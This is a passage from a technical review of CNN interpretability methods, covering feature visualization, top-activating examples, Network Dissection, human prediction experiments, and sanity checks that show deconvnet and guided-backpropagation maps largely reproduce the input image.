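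Without stronger constraints, the result is mostly noise that happens to excite the unit. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, therefore alternate each step up the gradient with a step that makes the image more regular, for example by shrinking extreme pixel values or blurring:

$$x \leftarrow r_\theta\Big(x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x}\Big)$$

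Here $a_i$ is the activation, $\eta$ the step size and $r_\theta$ the regularizing operation. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) arrange such methods on a spectrum by strength of regularization. With no regularization, the optimizer produces patterns that never occur in real images. With a strong learned model of natural images, it produces realistic pictures, but it's unclear what came from the network under study and what from the learned model. At the far end are top-activating examples, which are real images.

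If every top-activating example of a unit shows a dog on grass, a reader can't tell from the examples alone which of the two matters. An optimized image need not include the grass unless it raises the activation. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) notes that the dataset may also lack the most informative images.

The other weakness is that the nine-image grids in the deconvnet paper can miss some of what a feature map responds to. Yosinski and colleagues built a tool that plots live activations and shows synthetic images, the nine top patches and their deconvnet pictures side by side. One layer 5 feature map had nine top images of dog faces but also responded to flowers on a blanket, which appeared in neither the nine images nor their deconvnet pictures. The synthetic images showed part of this response. Another map's top nine images were all human faces, but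 it also responded to cats and lions.

Optimization can also miss part of what a unit responds to, because it usually produces one extreme image. Olah and colleagues describe a unit whose synthetic image looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. When they optimized several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, so fur texture described the unit better. The dataset examples supported this description, and one was a spoon with the colour and texture of fur. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. A dataset can also supply images from the middle of a unit's activation range, which optimization ordinarily does not.

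A person still has to name what both kinds of picture show. Zhou, Bau and Torralba (2017), in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, replace this judgement with a score, using a method called Network Dissection. It compares the areas where a unit is most active with areas that people have labelled with objects, parts, textures and other concepts. An area counts as most active if the unit's activation there is above a cutoff that only 0.5% of positions in the dataset exceed. The score is the overlap of the two areas divided by their union. In the last convolutional layer of a network of Krizhevsky's design, 49 units qualified as object detectors, for 21 kinds of object. But Zhou and colleagues require a score of only 0.04, so a "dog detector" by this standard may miss most dog pixels or respond to much besides dogs.

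Top-activating examples are still a common starting point for labels. Researchers who study language models use them to label the features of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that represent a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. The examples are passages of text, and another language model often writes the label. As with the flower response, a label based on the strongest examples may not fit the weaker ones, so researchers have to check those to know whether it does.

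### Can people use the pictures to predict activations?

If a picture conveys what a unit responds to, it should help people predict the unit's response to new images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, using feature maps from many layers of the convnet Inception V1 (GoogLeNet). In each trial, a participant saw some reference images that excited one feature map strongly and some that excited it least, then chose which of two new photographs would also excite it strongly. The references were either natural photographs or synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' method.

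| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Synthetic | 82 ± 4% |
| Natural | 92 ± 2% |
| One synthetic image | 65 ± 5% |
| One natural image | 73 ± 4% |

People did little better than chance without reference images. Natural reference images also made them more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster. Experts did no better than lay people, and feature maps chosen for interpretability gave no significant advantage over randomly chosen ones. The first experiment had only 10 participants, but a second with 23 replicated its findings.

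The design favours natural images in one respect, because the photographs participants chose between came from the same dataset as the natural references. A participant could succeed by matching overall appearance, including the background, without knowing which part excited the feature map. Borowski and colleagues also chose photographs from the extremes of the activation range to make the task as easy as possible, so the results are closer to an upper limit than to typical performance. They did not test deconvnet pictures.

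In 2021 Zimmermann and colleagues followed up with a task that is harder to solve by matching images. They asked people which of two places in a photograph, if covered with a square, would change a unit's activation more. Synthetic images helped somewhat, about as much as natural ones did. This weakens the main argument for optimization, that it isolates what causes a response.

### Manipulated feature visualizations

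Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a synthetic image can be entirely unrelated to what a unit does on photographs. They built a small circuit around two existing units, $F$, which responds to feathers, and $D$, which responds to donuts. A separately trained classifier $E$ outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for a synthetic one. With a large constant $k$, the new unit is in effect

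$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(F - k(1 - E)\big) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(D - kE\big)$$

On a photograph $E$ is 1, so the second term vanishes and $A$ equals $F$. During activation maximization $E$ is 0, so $A$ equals $D$ and the optimizer produces an image of a donut. This works because the optimizer starts from noise and never produces an image that the classifier, which was 99.49% accurate, labels as a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues replaced the visualizations of the whole last layer of Inception V1 this way, and top-1 accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a second method that needs no classifier, they made the visualizations of all 512 units in a layer of ResNet-50 nearly identical, with no change in accuracy.

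The first manipulation would leave the top-activating examples intact, because $A$ behaves like $F$ on photographs. An auditor who compared these examples with the synthetic images would notice the mismatch. Geirhos and colleagues present the attack as a proof of concept and concede that it may rarely be plausible, since it requires control of the network. They also prove that feature visualization can't be guaranteed to be reliable when nothing else is known about the network.

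Geirhos and colleagues' evidence on ordinary networks is more relevant to everyday use. They argue that if a synthetic "cat" image captures what a cat unit responds to, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They found that the network processes the two largely along different paths, and they conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. That conclusion seems too strong. An image made to isolate one feature lacks most of what a cat photograph contains, so some of the other units should respond differently, and synthetic images did help Borowski's participants predict how units respond to real photographs. Geirhos and colleagues themselves say that feature visualizations can still be useful for analysing what a network represents.

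## Tests of whether the pictures depend on the unit, the class and the weights

Geirhos and colleagues had to alter a network to make its synthetic images unrelated to what its units do. Deconvnet pictures may be only weakly related to what the units do even in an ordinary network, because much of what reaches the pixels could come from the photograph. Several teams tested this by changing the unit, the class or the trained weights and checking whether the picture changed.

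### Changing the unit but not the photograph

In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi pointed out that Zeiler and Fergus took the switches from photographs that excite the unit strongly, so the switches carry information about the unit before the deconvnet runs. If a feature map responds to dog faces, its top nine photographs contain dog faces, and a method that only traced the outlines in any photograph would also produce nine drawings of dog faces.

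To separate the two influences, Mahendran and Vedaldi ran AlexNet, Krizhevsky's 2012 network, on a photograph of a house. They stored the switches and the ReLU masks, which record which units had positive inputs. With these fixed, they started the backward pass from the most active unit, from another unit chosen at random, and from a random positive mixture of all the units. They did this at the last pooling layer and at the class scores, using the deconvnet, the gradient and a hybrid that combines both ReLU rules, as guided backpropagation does.

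The pictures barely changed, especially in the deeper layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that such pictures are poor direct descriptions of individual units.

The deconvnet uses only the switches from the stored information, but these contain a lot of information about the photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi trained networks to reconstruct photographs from AlexNet's output and the stored information. The error was 36% lower with the switches alone than with the masks alone, and adding the masks to the switches lowered it by only another 15%.

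However, the sharpness of the pictures depends more on the deconvnet's ReLU than on the switches. In a comparison of eight backward passes, edges appeared only when the pass included this ReLU. With both ReLU rules, the object was still recognizable when every pooled value went to the centre of its region instead of the position stored in the switch.

Mahendran and Vedaldi judged the fixed-switch test by eye. Their deconvnet pictures were also less sharp than the published ones, perhaps because they could not obtain the custom version of AlexNet that Zeiler and Fergus had used. The units in that network might have had more influence on the pictures.

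In the 2013 paper, the grass map's projections showed the grass and left out the objects in front of it, which suggests that the pictures may depend on the unit. Projecting from other layer 5 maps, at the same positions in the same nine photographs, would show whether the grass depended on the map. Neither paper reports this comparison.

### Finding the main object

Mahendran and Vedaldi also measured how well the pictures locate the main object in a photograph. They used 4,276 ImageNet photographs in which the object's area was known. For each one, they started from the highest class score and passed the resulting picture to GrabCut, a program that turns a rough map into a segmented object. For comparison, they gave GrabCut the same blurred blob in the centre of every photograph. The results for AlexNet were:

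| Map given to GrabCut | Overlap with the object | Pixels classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 57.1% | 82.8% |
| Hybrid | 55.6% | 82.3% |
| Deconvnet | 48.3% | 75.9% |
| Central blob | 46.3% | 79.0% |

The deconvnet scored slightly better than the blob on overlap (the shared area divided by the combined area) and worse on pixels. This counts against using it to find the object behind a classification. But like the pointing game, the task doesn't test pictures of single units, and an accurate picture of a grass detector would also score badly.

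Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the gradient emphasized whatever foreground object the network had detected, largely regardless of which class unit they chose. The gradient's better score therefore doesn't show that it depends on the class.

### Why a random network can redraw its input

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, offered a mathematical explanation for this insensitivity. They began with an untrained network that has one convolutional layer with $N$ filters, a ReLU and a fully connected layer that produces class scores. All its weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$.

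Take one patch $y$ of the photograph. Let $w_i$ be the weights of filter $i$, and $V_i$ the weight that connects its output at this patch to the chosen class score. At this patch, guided backpropagation draws

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(V_i, 0)\;\mathbf{1}(w_i \cdot y > 0)\; w_i$$

This sum approximately reproduces the patch, for the following reasons:

1. The forward mask removes every filter that was inactive on the patch. The remaining filters all point at least partly in the patch's direction.
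2. Their components in other directions cancel on average, leaving only the direction of the patch:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w_i\,\mathbf{1}(w_i \cdot y > 0)\,\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

3. The backward ReLU removes negative values of $V_i$, so the sum never subtracts a filter. The remaining values are independent of the filters and, on average, only scale the result.
4. Adding the overlapping patches rebuilds the photograph.

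The chosen class affects the formula only through $V_i$, and averaging over many filters removes its influence, so the picture is approximately the same for every class. Because the formula returns all patches at equal strength, the last step also assumes that the original patches have about the same norm.

A two-pixel patch, (1, 0), shows why both ReLU rules are necessary. With the filters (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), only the first two are active. If all the $V_i$ are 1, guided backpropagation adds the two active filters and gets (2, 0), which is twice the patch. The deconvnet has no forward mask, so it adds all four and gets (0, 0). The gradient uses only the active filters but also allows negative $V_i$. If $V_i$ is 1 for the first filter and −1 for the second, the gradient gives (0, 2), which doesn't resemble the patch. With many random filters, the deconvnet and the gradient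 both produce noise.

Adding max pooling makes the deconvnet start to recover the photograph as well. After the ReLU, inactive positions hold zeros, so the largest value in a pooling region usually comes from a position where the filter was active. The switches therefore send the signal back mostly to active positions, which has much the same effect as the forward mask.

The match is imperfect because pooling keeps only one position even when several are active, and still selects one when all are zero. Nie and colleagues suggest that these errors may explain the texture-like artifacts in deconvnet pictures.

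The number of filters needed depends on their size. For 3-by-3 filters on a colour image, Nie and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 are enough to keep the error below 0.1. A fully connected layer would need far more units, because each unit covers the whole image. In their experiments, a fully connected layer with 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than a convolutional layer with 64 filters.

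### From random to trained networks

Nie and colleagues extended the argument to deep random networks by showing that the signal reaching the first layer still behaves approximately like independent random weights. They argued more loosely that the recovery is only partial in trained networks, because trained filters respond to particular patterns, such as edges, and patches without those patterns drop out.

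To explain why the chosen class still makes little difference, they point to two units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, a widely used convnet, whose weights have nearly identical histograms. This is weak evidence because two units can have the same distribution of weights but apply them to different features.

Their experiments support the overall account. In a three-layer convnet with random weights, only guided backpropagation produced a recognizable picture of a tabby cat. With max pooling added, the deconvnet did too. Both methods reproduced the photograph in fine detail in a VGG-16 with random weights, but kept only parts of it in the trained version.

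They also measured the effect of changing the class. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they chose two classes at random and calculated the distance between the resulting pictures. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for the deconvnet or guided backpropagation, whether VGG-16 had random or trained weights.

In another test, they altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the trained network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the other two pictures stayed almost the same. So a deconvnet picture of the class score would have shown a panda whether the network's answer was right or wrong.

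### Does the gradient depend on the class?

Both papers found that the deconvnet is insensitive to the chosen class, but they differ on the gradient. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) found that gradient maps depend only weakly on the class unit. Nie and colleagues describe these maps as very sensitive to the class, though they cite Mahendran and Vedaldi in support.

The results probably differ because Mahendran and Vedaldi looked at which part of the photograph stood out, while Nie and colleagues used every pixel to calculate the distance between maps. Gradient maps are noisy, and two independent noise patterns scaled to length 1 are about 1.41 apart even if both cover the same cat. A gradient map can therefore change at almost every pixel and still highlight the same object.

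The VGG-16 with random weights supports this explanation, because its gradient maps for different classes were also far apart, though it had learned nothing about any class. A large distance shows that the map changes with the chosen output, but not that it highlights the evidence for that output. A better test of whether the highlighted region follows the class would be to use photographs with several labelled objects and blur the maps before comparing them.

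### Randomizing the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned the comparison between trained and random networks into a general test. They replaced a network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. A map that stays the same can't help debug what the network has learned.

Gradient saliency maps and Grad-CAM passed this weight randomization test, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed it across all the networks and datasets. In one example, guided backpropagation produced almost indistinguishable pictures of a hand X-ray whether the network had been trained to estimate bone age or had completely random weights. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, which needs no trained network.

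"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" did not test the deconvnet. It mentions the method only as the forerunner of guided backpropagation and when describing the results of Nie and colleagues, which are more direct evidence. They applied the deconvnet to a VGG-16 with random weights, and it still produced a recognizable picture of a cat, so a recognizable picture does not show that the network has learned anything.

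The trained weights did have some effect in those experiments. Nie and colleagues found that the trained VGG-16 filtered out parts of the photograph that the network with random weights reproduced. When they kept the trained convolutional layers and randomized only the fully connected layers, guided backpropagation produced almost the same picture as in the fully trained network. The picture seems to depend on what the convolutional filters let through, not on how the fully connected layers use it.

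Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation's maps changed, but they still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. A viewer could easily take such a map for a sensible explanation.

### Objections to the randomization test

Later researchers agreed that an explanation should depend on the model but questioned whether the test measures this fairly. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) noted that guided backpropagation does badly when the weights are randomized but did better than the gradient in another kind of test. They blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions of each photograph and measured how much the classifier's output dropped, averaged over 1,000 photographs. The pattern was the same in three networks.

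Part of the conflict may come from noise. Maps score better on the test if they look different after randomization, and pure noise looks different every time. Binder and colleagues proved that unrelated noise scores close to the best possible result on structural similarity, one of the measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. Gradient maps are noisy, so they have an advantage on this test.

The other problem is that randomizing from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. Units that were strongly active stay that way, and they tend to dominate the output whatever the random weights above them. Suppose one of two equally large groups of units is ten times as active as the other. When the stronger group's contribution is positive, the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of matching that contribution, according to the theorem by Binder and colleagues. A faithful map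 should therefore keep some of its structure when the upper layers are randomized.

Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomization has an effect, not to rank methods that pass. Their defence doesn't fully answer the criticism of guided backpropagation, because its pictures also persisted when no trained layer was left. The method's good result in the blurring test is also compatible with image recovery, since blurring the main object's edges would probably harm the classifier's performance whether or not the map reflected how the network classified the image.

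The results of these tests also depend on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built images with several objects and trained different networks to classify different objects. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation passed on these tasks, because they highlighted the object that determined the label and their maps clearly differed from those of a random network. In an ordinary photograph with one main object, a trained and a random network may produce similar maps because there is little else to highlight.

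Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one version, they averaged each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the photograph before comparing maps. Gradient methods then did worse, as expected from Binder's argument, while guided backpropagation's scores barely changed. But the largest gap between methods on VGG-16 shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34, so the noise that averaging removes explains a small part of the original difference.

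Their other version measures how much more complex a map becomes after complete randomization. None of the ten methods was consistently best across networks and datasets, and Hedström and colleagues concluded that all performed poorly in absolute terms.

Researchers still use the original test to support new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed substantially when the weights were randomized, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model really sees. That conclusion is too strong, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong regions.

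### Recovered input as information

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, accept that such pictures resemble the input but dispute that this makes them useless. They studied guided backpropagation, RectGrad, layer-wise relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition, all of which modify the backward pass. In their view, these maps show what information from the input the network uses, rather than how important each pixel is.

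They measure how closely a map $R$ matches an image $x$ by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\alpha(R, x) = \frac{\langle R, x \rangle}{\lVert R \rVert\,\lVert x \rVert}$$

All four methods start from the gradient and remove some of its negative terms. Zheng and colleagues prove that in a random network with one hidden layer and enough filters, removing these terms makes the map approximately equal to the input. Their proof covers more methods than the one by Nie and colleagues and requires only that the weights favour no direction, not that they be normally distributed. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a signal that matches one layer's activations produces a better match in the layer below. The match can therefore improve at each step down through the network, even when the upper weights are random.

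If this is right, the maps should change when an intervention disrupts the matching process. Zheng and colleagues tested this by removing most of the weights in the upper layers instead of randomizing them, and the maps lost much of their content. They also questioned Binder's explanation, because starting from only the weakest 10% of active units in the higher layers gave maps that matched the input about as well as starting from the strongest 10%. Large activations therefore don't seem to be essential.

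The maps matched the input less closely in a trained VGG-16 than in one with random weights. For a photograph of a bird, the maps lost the leaves and branches but kept the bird's edges. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that the maps show what information remains after the network's filtering.

They then fed guided backpropagation's maps back into a small image classifier as input. The network's decision changed little for some images and considerably for others. The network was more often right about the images for which its decision changed little, so the maps do carry information related to its performance.

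This defence is only partial, because information can pass through the filters without affecting which of two classes the network predicts. A map that is nearly the same for "cat" and "dog" can't show why the network predicted one rather than the other. We also learn little about a unit from its map if another unit would have given almost the same one.

The deconvnet is not among the four methods and doesn't fit their definition, because they all keep the gradient's forward mask and remove further terms, while the deconvnet drops the mask. Max pooling partly makes up for the missing mask, so the theory may extend to deconvnets with switches, but Zheng and colleagues neither prove nor test this.
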